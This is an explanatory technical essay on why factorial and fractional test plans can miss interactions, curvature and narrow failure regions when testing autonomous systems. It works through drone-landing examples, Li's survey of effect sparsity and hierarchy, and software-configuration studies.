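# Design of experiments for autonomous systems with emergent behaviour: why factorial test plans break down

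## What does a factorial test plan do, and what does it assume?

Design of experiments is the branch of statistics that deals with choosing which tests to run when there are too many conditions to try them all. Its best-known tool is the factorial plan. The tester changes several conditions together in a fixed pattern, rather than one at a time, then works out how much each contributed to the result and how much its effect depends on the others. From this small set of tests, the tester infers how the system would behave in tests that nobody ran. Agronomists, chemical engineers and bearing manufacturers have relied on such inferences for decades, but it is much less clear whether they hold for autonomous systems.

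In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a roadmap for military testers, Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) define an autonomous system as anything that makes decisions from information about its environment within the constraints of a task. They acknowledge that this definition includes landmines; it also includes a drone that finds its own landing pad. They define emergent behaviour as an effect of interacting parts that none of the parts has on its own, whether expected or unexpected, wanted or unwanted. A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs the tester can observe without knowing how the system turns one into the other.

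John Bennet Lawes and Joseph Henry Gilbert used factorial plans on crops in the nineteenth century at Rothamsted, an English agricultural research station. In 1926 the statistician Ronald Fisher argued against the common advice to investigate one question at a time, and his textbook *The Design of Experiments* (Fisher, 1937; first published in 1935) has a chapter on the factorial method. Fractional plans, which run only a chosen part of the full factorial plan, go back to *The fractional replication of factorial arrangements* (Finney, 1943). Rothamsted's catalogue dates that paper to 1943, but later writers usually cite it as 1945.

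Military testers adopted designed experiments late. According to the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that works for the Pentagon, no standard methodology for testing military systems existed until about 2010. In the United States, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees operational tests, which are trials of major new systems under realistic conditions. The heads of the military test agencies endorsed the approach in DOT&E's *Using Design of Experiments for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2009), but noted that it would not necessarily reduce the resources an adequate test needs. The decisive document was DOT&E's *Guidance on the use of Design of Experiments (DOE) in Operational Test* (2010), which listed what the director wanted to see before approving a test plan: a goal, measurable responses tied to the mission, the factors that affect them,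 a method for varying those factors across successive stages of testing, and figures for confidence and statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect). DOT&E's *Flawed Application of Design of Experiments (DOE) to Operational Test and Evaluation* (2013) credited all the agencies with using the methods "to varying degrees", but was written to complain that the Navy's test force was missing the intent of those methods.

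### Four landings

Suppose a delivery drone has to land on a marked pad, and the tester measures how far from the centre it comes down. That distance is the response. The tester varies two conditions, wind and light, which are the factors, and gives each of them two settings, or levels: calm and windy, bright and dim. One landing at one combination of levels is a run. A full factorial plan runs every combination, here four, with these (invented) results:

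| | Bright | Dim |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1.0 m | 1.5 m |
| Windy | 2.0 m | 4.5 m |

A tester who changes one factor at a time would start in calm air and bright light, where the drone misses its landing point by 1.0 m. Adding wind increases the error by 1.0 m, and dimming the light in calm air increases it by 0.5 m. The tester would therefore expect an error of 1.0 + 1.0 + 0.5 = 2.5 m on a windy evening. The actual error is 4.5 m, which the tester would not discover because they never test wind and dim light together.

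With all four numbers, the factorial tester can calculate the effect of each factor and the interaction between them. Wind adds 1.0 m in bright light (from 1.0 to 2.0) and 3.0 m in dim light (from 1.5 to 4.5). The main effect of wind is the average of these, 2.0 m. Dim light adds 0.5 m in calm air and 2.5 m in wind, so the main effect of light is 1.5 m. The interaction measures how much the effect of one factor depends on the level of the other. By convention, it is half the difference between the two wind effects, (3.0 − 1.0)/2 = 1.0 m. The two light effects give the same value, (2.5 − 0.5)/2 = 1.0 m. With an interaction this large, the main effect of wind needs careful interpretation, because wind did not add 2.0 m in either bright or dim light.

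Interactions of this size occur in practice. At the bearing manufacturer SKF, engineers planned to compare a cheap cage with the standard one in eight runs. The statistician Christer Hellstrand showed them that the same eight runs could test two more factors, the heat treatment of the inner ring and the osculation of the outer ring (how closely the groove fits the balls). The cage hardly affected bearing life. On a relative scale, bearing life was 18 with neither of the other two changes, 21 with the heat treatment, 23 with the osculation, and 106 with both. Adding the separate gains would have predicted 26.

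Factorial plans also need fewer runs than one-at-a-time testing for the same precision. In the drone example, the estimate of each main effect is the difference between the average of two landings and the average of the other two, so all four landings contribute to both estimates. The one-at-a-time tester compares single landings, and would need six (two at each of three settings) to match that precision, but would still learn nothing about the interaction.

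To predict, the tester turns the effects into an equation. Write *w* for wind, with −1 for calm and +1 for windy, and *l* for light, with −1 for bright and +1 for dim. Then

y = 2.25 + 1.0*w* + 0.75*l* + 0.5*wl*

where *y* is the landing error in metres. The constant 2.25 is the average of the four landings. The other coefficients are half the corresponding effects, because going from −1 to +1 is a move of two units. For wind and dim light the equation gives 2.25 + 1.0 + 0.75 + 0.5 = 4.5, as it should. It reproduces the other three landings just as exactly, but this is no evidence in its favour, since four measurements always fix four coefficients.

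The equation becomes useful, and risky, when it predicts errors away from the corners. If calm means 0 m/s and windy means 10 m/s, a wind of 5 m/s corresponds to *w* = 0. In light halfway between the two levels, *l* = 0 as well, and the predicted error is 2.25 m. At 7.5 m/s in the same light, *w* = 0.5 and the predicted error is 2.75 m. The tester has flown neither of these landings. The equation describes a response surface, which is the response as a function of all the factors, but the tester has measured that surface at only four points.

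Real landings also scatter. Estimating four coefficients uses up all four runs and leaves no data for estimating the scatter, so the tester cannot tell a wind effect from chance. One extra run helps little. According to JMP, a maker of statistical software, a tester with only one degree of freedom to spare (one more measurement than coefficients) can confirm an effect only if it exceeds twelve times its standard error. The direct remedy is to fly each combination several times.

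### Leaving out half the runs

Now add a third factor, payload, with the levels empty (−1) and loaded (+1). The full plan has eight runs. Call wind A, light B and payload C, and suppose the budget allows four. The usual device is to keep the four combinations of A and B and to set C in each run equal to the product of the other two, C = AB. Suppose further, though the tester does not know it, that payload has no influence on the landing whatever. The results are then the old ones:

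| Wind (A) | Light (B) | Payload (C = AB) | Landing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| calm (−) | bright (−) | loaded (+) | 1.0 m |
| windy (+) | bright (−) | empty (−) | 2.0 m |
| calm (−) | dim (+) | empty (−) | 1.5 m |
| windy (+) | dim (+) | loaded (+) | 4.5 m |

The two loaded landings average 2.75 m and the two empty ones 1.75 m, so the tester concludes that a payload adds 1.0 m. The difference actually comes from the interaction of wind and light, which this plan cannot distinguish from the effect of payload because the column of signs for payload is identical to the column for the product AB. This mixing of effects in a single estimate is called aliasing. *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, a page in the engineering statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that building the third column from the first two makes it impossible to estimate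 the interaction separately from the main effect of the third factor. *Fractional Factorial Designs*, a set of lecture slides by Rocke (2025), gives a simpler example, in which a chemist makes every hot run with 1.0% catalyst and every cooler run with 1.5%, so no analysis can separate the effect of temperature from that of catalyst.

The wind and light estimates are also mixed with interactions. In all four runs the product ABC equals +1, which statisticians write as I = ABC. Multiplying both sides by a letter, and dropping any letter that appears twice, gives the aliases A = BC, B = AC and C = AB. The wind estimate is therefore the wind effect plus the interaction of light and payload. It is the correct 2.0 m here only because that interaction is zero.

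A tester who assumes that all interactions vanish will fit y = 2.25 + 1.0*w* + 0.75*l* + 0.5*p*, where *p* is payload. This equation fits the four landings perfectly, but its predictions for the four untested combinations are each wrong by 1.0 m. It predicts a landing error of 0.0 m for an empty drone in calm, bright conditions, where the true figure is 1.0 m, and 3.5 m for an empty drone in windy, dim conditions, where the true figure is 4.5 m. For the other two combinations, its predictions are 1.0 m too high. The tester could not have detected the problem from the data.

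The tester can separate the two effects by flying the other half of the plan, where C = −AB, but that means flying all eight runs. The payload estimate from the second half is −1.0 m. The first estimate was the payload effect plus the interaction, and the second is the payload effect minus the interaction. Half their sum is therefore the payload effect (zero), and half their difference is the interaction (1.0 m).

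Statisticians grade fractions by their resolution, which for plans of this kind is the number of letters in the shortest product that stays constant across the runs. ABC has three letters, so the drone plan has resolution III. Its main effects are mixed with two-factor interactions but not with one another. Four factors in eight runs, with D = ABC, give resolution IV. Main effects are then mixed only with three-factor interactions, but two-factor interactions are still mixed with each other (AB with CD, for instance). Five factors in sixteen runs, with E = ABCD, give resolution V, where main effects and two-factor interactions are mixed only with interactions of three or more factors. Five is the smallest number of factors for which a half fraction achieves this. *Recent developments in the design of field experiments*, a paper of 1946, judged that aliasing makes fractions of little use below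 five factors.

A fractional design saves runs by assuming that the aliases of the interesting effects are small. DOT&E's *Common Test Designs*, a short official summary, bases this assumption on sparsity of effects, the principle that some of the main effects and low-order interactions dominate most systems. It adds that fractional designs which allow for two-way interactions are typically adequate to characterise performance. This is a generalisation about systems that people have already tested, and no theorem supports it.

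### Between the levels

A test with two levels per factor can detect a slope but not a curve. The check that needs the fewest extra runs is a centre point, a run with every numerical factor halfway between its levels. The drone equation predicts 2.25 m there. If the tester flies that landing and measures 3.0 m, and scatter can't explain the difference, the surface is curved.

A centre point cannot show which factor causes the curvature. A curved model needs terms in *w*² and *l*², but both squares equal 1 at every corner, so the corner runs cannot separate these terms from each other or from the constant. Adding a centre run gives only the sum of their coefficients. If the error curves upwards with wind and downwards with light by the same amount, that sum is zero. The error at the centre is then exactly 2.25 m, and the check passes despite the curvature. To find the source of curvature,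 the tester must set each continuous factor at three or more levels, as JMP notes.

Response-surface plans do this. They fit a quadratic equation, which for two factors is

y = b₀ + b₁*w* + b₂*l* + b₁₂*wl* + b₁₁*w*² + b₂₂*l*²

with six coefficients to estimate. A common choice, the central composite plan, adds to the four corners a centre point and two points on each factor's axis, nine distinct settings in all. The chemical industry developed such plans for tuning processes step by step, and DOT&E recommends second-order models for their flexibility. A quadratic is still a very smooth object, with at most one peak or trough along each axis. It cannot represent a jump.

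### Four assumptions

Every inference in the drone example rests on some part of the following list, and no inference needs more than it uses.

A factorial test plan assumes that the tester varied the right factors. Suppose the tester flew the dim landings in the evening, when the pad was wet. The "light effect" may then be an effect of water on the camera image, in which case it will vanish on a dry evening. The problem is harder to notice when a factor never changed. If every landing took place on a white pad, the results hold for white pads, and the data can't show whether colour matters. Randomising the order of the runs protects against conditions that drift over the day, but not against a pad colour that stays the same. The 2010 guidance leaves the choice of factors to operators and engineers who know the subject, and DOT&E later asked for a list refined from prior testing. Porter and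 colleagues think this works for flight performance, because aerospace engineers are very confident about what drives an aircraft's behaviour. They see no such ground for confidence with a system that makes decisions, because the system may not have used the information that the tester varied.

A fractional factorial plan must assume that high-order interactions are negligible, and how strong this assumption must be depends on the plan's resolution. At resolution III, even two-factor interactions have to be small for the main-effect estimates to be reliable, while at resolution V only interactions of three or more factors have to be small. Testers often make the same assumption with a full factorial plan, when they fly each combination once and use the estimates of the highest-order interactions to measure scatter.

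A factorial plan assumes that the response changes gradually between levels. Continuity means that a small enough change in the factors makes only a small change in the response. Interpolation needs more than this, because a continuous surface can still have a narrow spike between two tested points. If the drone switches from camera to satellite navigation below some threshold of light, even continuity may fail. Half light in full wind could then give 2.0 m or 4.5 m, depending on the threshold, and the equation's prediction of 3.25 m would be wrong either way.

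The plan assumes that the runs are independent, meaning that one landing doesn't affect the next and no hidden factor affects several landings at once. Ten landings on one gusty evening provide less information about windy evenings in general than ten landings on separate windy evenings. One landing can also affect the next by draining the battery, or through software that updates its wind estimate from flight to flight. When runs aren't independent, the estimated effects may still be roughly right, but the tester will think they are more precise than they are.

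NIST's *Process Improvement*, the handbook chapter on industrial experiments, groups the assumptions differently. It lists a capable measurement system, a stable process, a simple model and well-behaved residuals (the gaps between measured and fitted values). Its "simple model" covers both negligible interactions and gradual change in the response. For autonomous systems, it helps to treat these two as separate assumptions, because either can fail without the other. For example, a sudden jump in the response that depends only on light involves no interaction, while a smooth response surface can include a strong interaction of all three factors.

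| What the tester infers | What the inference needs |
|---|---|
| The average error at a tested combination | Independent runs, and the same background conditions on the next occasion |
| That wind, and nothing that came with it, made the error grow | The above, and the right factors |
| A main effect from a fraction | The above, and negligible aliases |
| The error at a combination of tested levels that a fraction left out | The above, with every interaction missing from the equation negligible |
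| The error at an untested level, e.g. 5 m/s, from a full plan | Independent runs, the right factors, and a gradual response that the equation's shape matches |
| The same from a fraction | All four assumptions |

The first row shows why a full factorial is robust. Its effects only rearrange the measured averages, so it describes the tested combinations correctly whether the response between them changes smoothly, curves or jumps. For factors with no intermediate values, such as the choice between two cameras, that may be all the tester wants. Wind and light vary continuously, and the plan tests only four points in their range.

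Some of these assumptions are also easier to check than others. Running the complementary half of a fractional design reveals interactions that the first half could not separate from other effects. Centre points reveal some curvature but miss a jump or spike elsewhere, and repeating early runs at the end of the day shows drift. The plan has no such check for a factor that nobody thought to vary. The tester has to learn about it some other way, usually by knowing how the system works.

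## How fast does the number of tests grow, and what keeps it affordable?

The simplest protection against a forgotten factor is to vary more factors, but each added factor multiplies the number of runs in a full factorial plan by its number of levels. Ten factors at three levels need 3¹⁰ = 59,049 runs, and twenty factors at two levels need 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. In the doctoral thesis *Observation-Driven Configuration of Complex Software Systems*, Sage (2003) calculated how long such a plan would take for a directory server, a program that looks up names and addresses for other programs. Ten of its settings with four values each allow 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. At thirty minutes per measurement, testing them all would take almost sixty years.

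A simulator that runs a thousand times as many landings as a field trial can cover only about ten more two-level factors, since each added factor doubles the number of tests and 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

The number of coefficients the tester usually wants to estimate grows much more slowly. An equation for *k* two-level factors with a constant, all main effects and all two-factor interactions has 1 + *k* + *k*(*k* − 1)/2 coefficients. For twenty factors, that is 1 + 20 + 190 = 211.

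| Factors | Full plan, two levels | Full plan, three levels | Pairs | Triples | Coefficients up to pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 243 | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 59,049 | 45 | 120 | 56 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 3.5 billion | 190 | 1,140 | 211 |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 780 | 9,880 | 821 |

Doubling the number of factors squares the number of tests in a full plan, but only roughly quadruples the number of coefficients that involve at most two factors. A full two-level plan for twenty factors would give 1,048,576 coefficients, and all but 211 of them describe interactions of three or more factors. *Design of Experiments for Screening* (2015) calls full plans wasteful for this reason.

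### What fractions save

The full plan has far more runs than there are coefficients to estimate, so a tester can run just a fraction of it. Suppose there are ten factors, labelled A to K without I, which statisticians reserve for the constant. The tester runs all 2⁷ = 128 combinations of A to G and sets the other three factors by multiplication, with H = ABCG, J = BCDE and K = ACDF. The products that stay constant across the runs are then ABCGH, BCDEJ and ACDFK, and their products with one another, ADEGHJ, BDFGHK, ABEFJK and CEFGHJK. The shortest has five letters, so the plan has resolution V. It has an eighth of the runs in the full plan, but still more than twice as many as the 56 coefficients require. For twenty factors, a fraction of the same resolution exists with 512 runs, or one in every 2,048 of the full plan.

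Reduced plans save even more runs when each factor has three levels. A Box–Behnken plan sets two factors at a time to their highest or lowest levels and keeps the rest in the middle. For ten factors, it needs 2 × 10 × 9 + 1 = 181 runs by the formula in *Predicting Performance of Software Configurations* (2019), against 59,049 for the full plan. That study compared ways of choosing software settings to test and left out full factorials because of their size.

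The plans Plackett and Burman published in 1946 need even fewer runs. They estimate main effects only and come in multiples of four runs, so eleven factors fit into twelve runs and twenty into twenty-four. The drawback is that aliasing spreads each interaction across many estimates. In the drone example of the previous section, the half fraction added the whole 1.0 m interaction between wind and light to the payload estimate. In a twelve-run Plackett–Burman plan with eleven factors, the same interaction would shift the estimates of all nine other factors by a third of a metre, up or down. Each main effect estimate includes such contributions from 45 different pairs. Some will cancel, but the tester cannot know how many. *Predicting Performance of Software Configurations* therefore reserves these plans for cases where interactions are negligible compared with the effects of individual factors.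 *Summary of effect aliasing structure (SEAS)* (2017) also links their popularity to systems in which experimenters expect main effects to dominate.

A supersaturated plan has fewer runs than factors, so it cannot separate all the main effects without further assumptions. *Sequential Supersaturated Screening Experiments* (2026) tests a version that proceeds in rounds, using simulated systems with 40 to 200 factors. The simulations are set up so that only five factors have any influence (between four and twelve in one series with 80 factors). Such a trial can show how well the method finds five active factors among two hundred, but not how many active factors a real drone has.

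### Why autonomous systems have so many factors

The SKF engineers could describe their bearing test with three factors. For an autonomous system a list of thirty or forty is easy to write, mainly because the machine has taken over work that a person used to do. A human operator looks at the conditions and adjusts the system to them, so the tester of a piloted aircraft can leave much of the scenery to the pilot. An autonomous system has to cope with the scenery itself, and the tester has to find out whether it can. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), published in September of that year, makes this argument and groups the factors into families:

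| Family | Examples in the guidebook |
|---|---|
| Weather | temperature, pressure, humidity, cloud, precipitation, illumination, wind, currents, sun angle, visibility |
| Terrain | vegetation, structures, elevation, obstacles, surface hardness, snow and ice, colours |
| Background and clutter | vehicles, pedestrians, wildlife, bystanders, intruders, radio traffic |
| Threats | whatever an adversary may do |
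| Team-mates and friendly forces | their number, roles, communication and coordination |

All of these can vary in quantity, distance and timing. According to the guidebook, the possible conditions and scenarios "could easily be in the range of billions to trillions of combinations".

It shows no calculation, but the figure is easy to reach. The weather, terrain and clutter families alone contain about 25 named factors. Without counting adversaries or team-mates, these give 34 million combinations at two levels each and 847 billion at three. Some of these combinations never occur, such as heavy rain from a cloudless sky. The count also omits most conditions that do occur, because wind and sun angle can take far more than three values.

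Forty two-level factors have 1.1 trillion combinations, but if interactions of three or more factors are negligible, the tester needs to estimate only the 821 coefficients in the table above. A large number of combinations therefore doesn't rule out a factorial plan by itself. The Department of Defense recommends designed experiments for autonomous systems and notes that its regulations require scientific test design, but it does not expect these experiments to cover everything. Its guidebook describes the possible interactions between an autonomous system and the world as "unmanageably large" and advises testers to start with single components, such as a target detector and its camera. Testers then run large batches of simulations to find conditions in which the component always succeeds or always fails, and concentrate the expensive live tests on the remaining conditions.

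### Order, timing and memory

Weather and terrain give a finite list of conditions to test, but sequences of events have no fixed limit. Ten events can occur in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, even ignoring the time between them. If another drone hovers near the landing pad and each second either approaches, holds its position or retreats, it can behave in 3²⁰ ways, about 3.5 billion, over twenty seconds. Its action in each second is a separate three-level factor, so twenty seconds give twenty factors and forty seconds give forty. Adding one more drone to the forty-second test makes eighty. The tester can count the factors only after deciding how long the test lasts and who takes part.

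The landing drone also has a memory. If its software stores twenty yes-or-no items (such as pad seen, battery low, or one landing already aborted), it has 2²⁰ possible internal states, about a million, although many may never occur. Computer scientists call this growth state-space explosion. It makes a factorial plan hard to carry out because testers can rarely set an internal state directly, as they would a payload. They have to run the drone through a sequence of events that produces it.

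In Sage's measurements of the directory server, the effect of one setting depended on how long the server had been running. The setting gives the expected number of entries, which the server uses to decide how much data to keep in fast memory. After a ten-minute warm-up, throughput was steady for values up to 60,000 and from 170,000 upwards, but mostly erratic in between. After a longer warm-up, the upper steady region began at 120,000. At some values, repeated measurements of throughput differed by over 40%.

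A tester can respond by making the length of the warm-up another factor. But the type and order of the warm-up requests may matter too. The tester eventually has to limit how much history the plan covers, and anything earlier is a condition that nobody varied or recorded. The assumption that the tester has varied the right factors then depends on how quickly the effects of that earlier history fade.

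### How small are the interactions in practice?

Whether 512 runs can replace a million depends on how real systems behave. Statisticians rely on three assumptions about this. Effect sparsity means that only a few of the possible effects matter. Effect hierarchy means that main effects tend to be larger than two-factor interactions, which tend to be larger than three-factor interactions. Effect heredity means that an interaction is more likely to matter if its factors matter on their own.

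Experimenters had long treated these regularities as rules of thumb. Xiang Li, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out to measure them in *System Regularities in Design of Experiments and Their Application* (2006), and also published the analysis as an article with Nandan Sudarsanam and Daniel Frey. *A Graphical Comparison of Screening Designs using Support Recovery Probabilities* (2023) cites Li's work, along with one later study, for the claim that few interactions are active and that they are typically smaller than the active main effects.

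Li collected 46 full factorial experiments with two levels per factor from journals and textbooks in biology, chemistry, materials, manufacturing and mechanical engineering. Fractional plans would have been useless here because their analysis assumes that some interactions are zero. Many experimenters had measured several responses in the same runs, which gave 113 data sets in total. Twenty experiments had three factors, 22 had four, and only four had more.

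Li used a method by the statistician Russell Lenth to decide which effects were "active", meaning too large to be mere scatter. The method works without repeated runs. It multiplies the median size of all the estimated effects by 1.5 and sets aside every effect larger than 2.5 times the result. It then multiplies the median size of the remaining effects by 1.5 to estimate the scatter. An effect counts as active if it exceeds a certain multiple of this estimate. In an experiment on the brightness of laser-printed paper, which had 31 effects, the estimated scatter was 1.56 and the threshold was 3.45. Only the main effect of adding sodium sulphite exceeded the threshold.

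Across all the data sets, Li found the following:

| | Main effects | Two-factor interactions | Three-factor interactions | Four-factor interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 410 | 569 | 383 | 141 |
| Active | 170 | 63 | 26 | 4 |
| Share active | 41% | 11% | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| 95% confidence interval | 37–46% | 9–14% | 4.5–9.8% | 0.8–7.1% |

(The running text of the thesis at one point gives 7.4% and 2.2% for two-factor and three-factor interactions, but the counts support the higher figures.)

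The interactions were therefore sparse, but the main effects were not. To assess hierarchy, Li rescaled every response to run from 0 to 100 so that experiments could be compared. The median main effect was about four times the median two-factor interaction, which was more than twice the median three-factor interaction. However, many of the interactions were larger than the median main effect.

Heredity was the most pronounced of the three. Two-factor interactions were active in 33% of cases when both factors had active main effects, 4.5% when only one did and 0.48% when neither did. Three-factor interactions were active in 15% of cases when all three factors had active main effects, 6.7% when two did, 3.5% when one did and 1.2% when none did.

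Even these low percentages can mean many active interactions when a system has many factors. Li calculates the numbers for a system with 12 factors, which has 66 pairs and 220 triples. At 11% and 6.8%, about 7 pairs and 15 triples would be active. If a system had 20 factors and only 5 had active main effects, the heredity figures would give about 7 active pairs and 35 active triples. A resolution V plan would identify the pairs but treat all the triples as zero. In both examples, active triples outnumber active pairs because there are so many more triples, even though a smaller share of them is active.

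The calculation for twenty factors is an extrapolation, since 42 of the 46 experiments had only three or four. The percentages themselves may also be too high or too low. Li points out that experimenters often reserve a full factorial for factors that have survived an earlier screening, which would inflate the share of active effects. Lenth's method could understate that share, because it estimates scatter from the typical effect, which is reliable only if most effects are scatter. If most effects were real, the threshold would rise and the method would miss some of them. The method is also insensitive in small experiments. With three factors, as in nearly half the data sets, an effect has to exceed about 3.8 times the estimated scatter to count as active.

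Chance may also have contributed. The threshold is set for 95% confidence, so up to one in twenty effects that are pure scatter could cross it, and the interval for three-factor interactions includes 5%. But only 0.48% of the pairs with two inactive factors crossed the threshold, which suggests that false alarms were rare. The decline from main effects to higher interactions is well supported, but the exact share of active three-factor interactions, which matters most when there are many factors, is much less certain.

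One of the data sets is an exception. An engineer named Lloyd tested seven factors that might affect the drag in a disengaged wet clutch, which ideally transmits no torque. Five of the seven main effects were active, as were nine of the 21 two-factor interactions and seven of the 35 three-factor interactions. The grooving of the friction material had almost no main effect (0.067 foot-pounds, against 3.01 for rotation speed), yet it took part in five of the nine active two-factor interactions. Its interaction with speed measured −0.914, so grooving increased the drag at one speed and reduced it by nearly as much at the other, and the two effects nearly cancelled out in the average. A tester who screened the factors by their main effects would have dropped grooving.

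### Physics and know-how

Li suggests that the regularities arise from how the systems' physical behaviour and the experimenters' knowledge interact. The physical part of this explanation is plausible for clutches and chemical reactors because, over a modest range, many physical quantities respond roughly in proportion to a change, and the effects of several changes roughly add up.

Sparsity and hierarchy depend partly on the experimenter's choices. An engineer who tests a clutch has already left out dozens of irrelevant conditions and combined others into a single meaningful quantity. The engineer also chooses levels far enough apart to show an effect, but not so far apart that the clutch burns out. The scale of measurement matters too. When Li replaced the drag torque with its logarithm, the number of active two-factor interactions rose from nine to twelve. In other data, the same transformation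 can reduce the number. There is less reason to expect sparsity and hierarchy when nobody understands the system well enough to make these choices.

Software is a useful test case because no friction or heat flow smooths its responses, and its makers still know a good deal about it. Sage varied four settings of the directory server at three levels each: the expected number of entries, the maximum number of users, the number of parallel processes (threads) handling requests, and the number of threads searching the database. Running 27 of the 81 combinations four times each took 100 hours. The plan allowed for three of the six possible two-factor interactions. A check on 16 new combinations then found a significant interaction between the two thread counts, which the plan had left out, and no evidence for one of the three interactions it had included.

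The faulty assumptions did moderate damage. The original equation put 81% of the pairs of new combinations in the right order, compared with 84% for an equation with the correct interactions. The original equation ranked the best of the 16 combinations sixth, but the one it ranked first was actually second best. The method found a configuration 6% faster than the factory settings. The assumptions were good enough for tuning a server, which only requires a good combination, but a tester who has to vouch for the untested combinations would want more accurate predictions.

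Expert knowledge of the ranges was less dependable. The plan followed the manufacturer's recommended levels and varied the maximum number of users between 100 and 2,000. When Sage later tried a value of 10, throughput was five times as high as at any value between 14 and 3,000. This was by far the largest effect in the study.

Sage also explains why hierarchy can fail in software. One reason is that a bottleneck can hide the effects of other settings. In an earlier version of the server, four thread counts had no effect on throughput in any combination, because another setting was limiting it. A tester would have called all four inactive, which would have been wrong once the bottleneck was removed. The other reason comes from the study of accidents, where a hazard is often a set of conditions that do harm only when all of them are present.

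The algebra of such a hazard shows how badly a low-order equation can do. Let *y* be 1 if the system fails and 0 if it does not, and let five conditions *a* to *e* each be −1 when absent and +1 when present. If the system fails only when all five are present, then

y = (1 + *a*)(1 + *b*)(1 + *c*)(1 + *d*)(1 + *e*)/32

Multiplying this out gives 32 terms: a constant, five main effects, ten pairs, ten triples, five four-factor interactions and one five-factor interaction. Every term has the coefficient 1/32, so there is no hierarchy of effects, and the five-factor interaction is as large as each main effect. An equation that stops at pairs keeps 16 of the 32 terms, so it predicts 0.5 at the one combination that always fails. With ten conditions, it keeps 56 of 1,024 terms and predicts about 0.05. These predictions assume that the tester has run the full plan. Seven of the eight possible versions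 of the 128-run fraction described above omit the failing combination, and a tester who picks one of those will see no failures.

Programmers often write conditions of this form, but not every program behaves so badly. *Reliable Effects Screening*, by Yilmaz, Porter and colleagues, reports better results on three large software frameworks with hundreds of options between them. Their earlier method assumed that certain groups of options did not interact. They concede that its results could have been "wildly incorrect" if this was false, and that they could have checked it only by the exhaustive testing they wanted to avoid. The revised method includes a practical check of the key assumptions. It first screens for the few options that matter most to performance, then tests all combinations of those and sets the remaining options at random. They found that this identified the important options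 correctly and detected losses of performance quickly. Their result supports sparsity among the factors, and the method does not need hierarchy among the important options because it tests every combination of them.

The server and the frameworks are conventional software, so programmers wrote and named every option. Both of Li's explanations are even weaker for learned software. The Department of Defense warns that machine-learning components may have no underlying physics model that predicts their outputs consistently. Experimenters also know less about these components, because the features that a neural network picks out of a camera image may not match anything on the tester's list. In a delivery drone, aerodynamics still governs how far a gust pushes the aircraft, which gives a tester good reason to expect sparsity and hierarchy there, but that reason doesn't apply to the network that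 decides whether the grey square below is the landing pad.

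## Why can the interactions of an autonomous system not be assumed continuous?

If the network in the delivery drone mistakes a grey roof for the landing pad, the drone lands on the roof, perhaps twenty metres away, instead of missing the pad by an extra half metre. A slightly darker evening may be enough to cause this mistake. Testers often describe the problem as a discontinuous response, which is only partly right because a factorial plan can handle some jumps and can fail on a response surface that has none.

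Continuity is a weak property because it does not limit how sharply a response can change. Suppose the landing error climbs from 1 m to 20 m as the light falls from 40.0 to 39.9 lux, passing through every value in between. This response is continuous, but a straight line between tests at 30 and 50 lux predicts an error of 8.6 m at 42 lux, where the true error is 1 m.

A stronger claim is that the response changes little between neighbouring tests. If this holds, a tester who has flown at 4 m/s and 6 m/s can use either result for 5 m/s without an equation. A two-level plan cannot rely on this claim, because it tests each factor only at the ends of its range. If the landing error barely changed between calm air and a 10 m/s wind, there would be little wind effect to measure.

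Factorial interpolation instead assumes that the response stays close to a low-order polynomial, such as the equations for the drone landings. The response can change a great deal between tests as long as it follows the equation. In the four landings of the first example, the error rose from 1.0 m at one corner to 4.5 m at the opposite corner. The tester could still predict 2.25 m for the middle, because the equation gives only that value there.

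The claim about shape does not strictly require continuity. If a drone corrects its position in steps of 5 cm, its response jumps, but a smooth equation can still be right to within 5 cm everywhere, and a tester who needs half-metre accuracy can ignore the steps. A continuous and gentle response can also have the wrong shape. If the error rises steadily from 1 m in calm air to 2 m at 5 m/s and then falls back to 1 m at 10 m/s, a two-level plan that tests only calm air and 10 m/s predicts 1 m throughout.

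### A failure between the levels

A centre point would expose that last error, but other failures can escape it too. For example, if each factor is scaled from 0 at its lowest level to 1 at its highest, a system might fail only when factor 1 is between 0.2 and 0.4 and factor 2 is above 0.6. Factor 1 might be the height of the sun and factor 2 the glossiness of the pad, with glare blinding the camera only at certain angles.

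A full two-level plan tests the four corners. Factor 1 is either 0 or 1 in every run, so the tester records four successes. A full three-level plan adds the value 0.5 for each factor and records nine successes. Every main effect and interaction is zero in both plans. The fitted equation, with or without quadratic terms, predicts success everywhere, although the system fails in 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of the square.

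More runs at the same settings do not help. Flying each of the nine combinations ten times would produce ninety successes and an estimated scatter of zero. A statistical power calculation would show that the plan was very likely to detect any effect in the equation, but no term in the equation describes a failure in that band.

Four equally spaced levels (0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1) would catch this failure, in two of the sixteen runs. But if the band had run from 0.4 to 0.6, only the three-level plan would have caught it. Without knowing where the band lies, the tester has no reason to prefer one set of levels to the other.

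The plan also misses the failure if the edges of the failure region are smooth. If the landing error is 1 m outside the region and rises smoothly to 9 m in the middle, the response is continuous, but all nine runs still return 1 m. This happens because the region is narrow and lies between the tested levels.

Testing of driving software commonly assumes that failure regions are small. According to *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), the scenarios in which a system breaks a safety rule make up only a small part of all possible scenarios. A tester who finds one such scenario and then alters it at random may therefore leave the failure region. The paper uses this to argue for a more directed search. It does not measure the width of the regions for each factor, so it supports the claim that failure regions are small but not the 8% figure.

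### One failing combination in 1,024

Adding levels does not help with factors that can have only two, such as a switch or a choice between two cameras. The previous section described a hazard that occurs only when several conditions are all present. If there are ten two-level factors and the hazard requires a specific setting of each, exactly one of the 1,024 combinations fails.

If a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0, the single failure makes the average of the 512 runs at one level of each factor 1/512, while the average at the other level is 0. Each main effect is the difference between these averages, so it is either +1/512 or −1/512. The same holds for every interaction, because its column of signs also divides the runs into two halves of 512. The full plan therefore yields 1,023 effects, all of the same size.

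Effect sparsity therefore fails as completely as effect hierarchy does. Lenth's method for picking out active effects estimates the scatter as 1.5/512. This is larger than any of the effects, so the method attributes all 1,023 of them to chance, even though the results contain no randomness.

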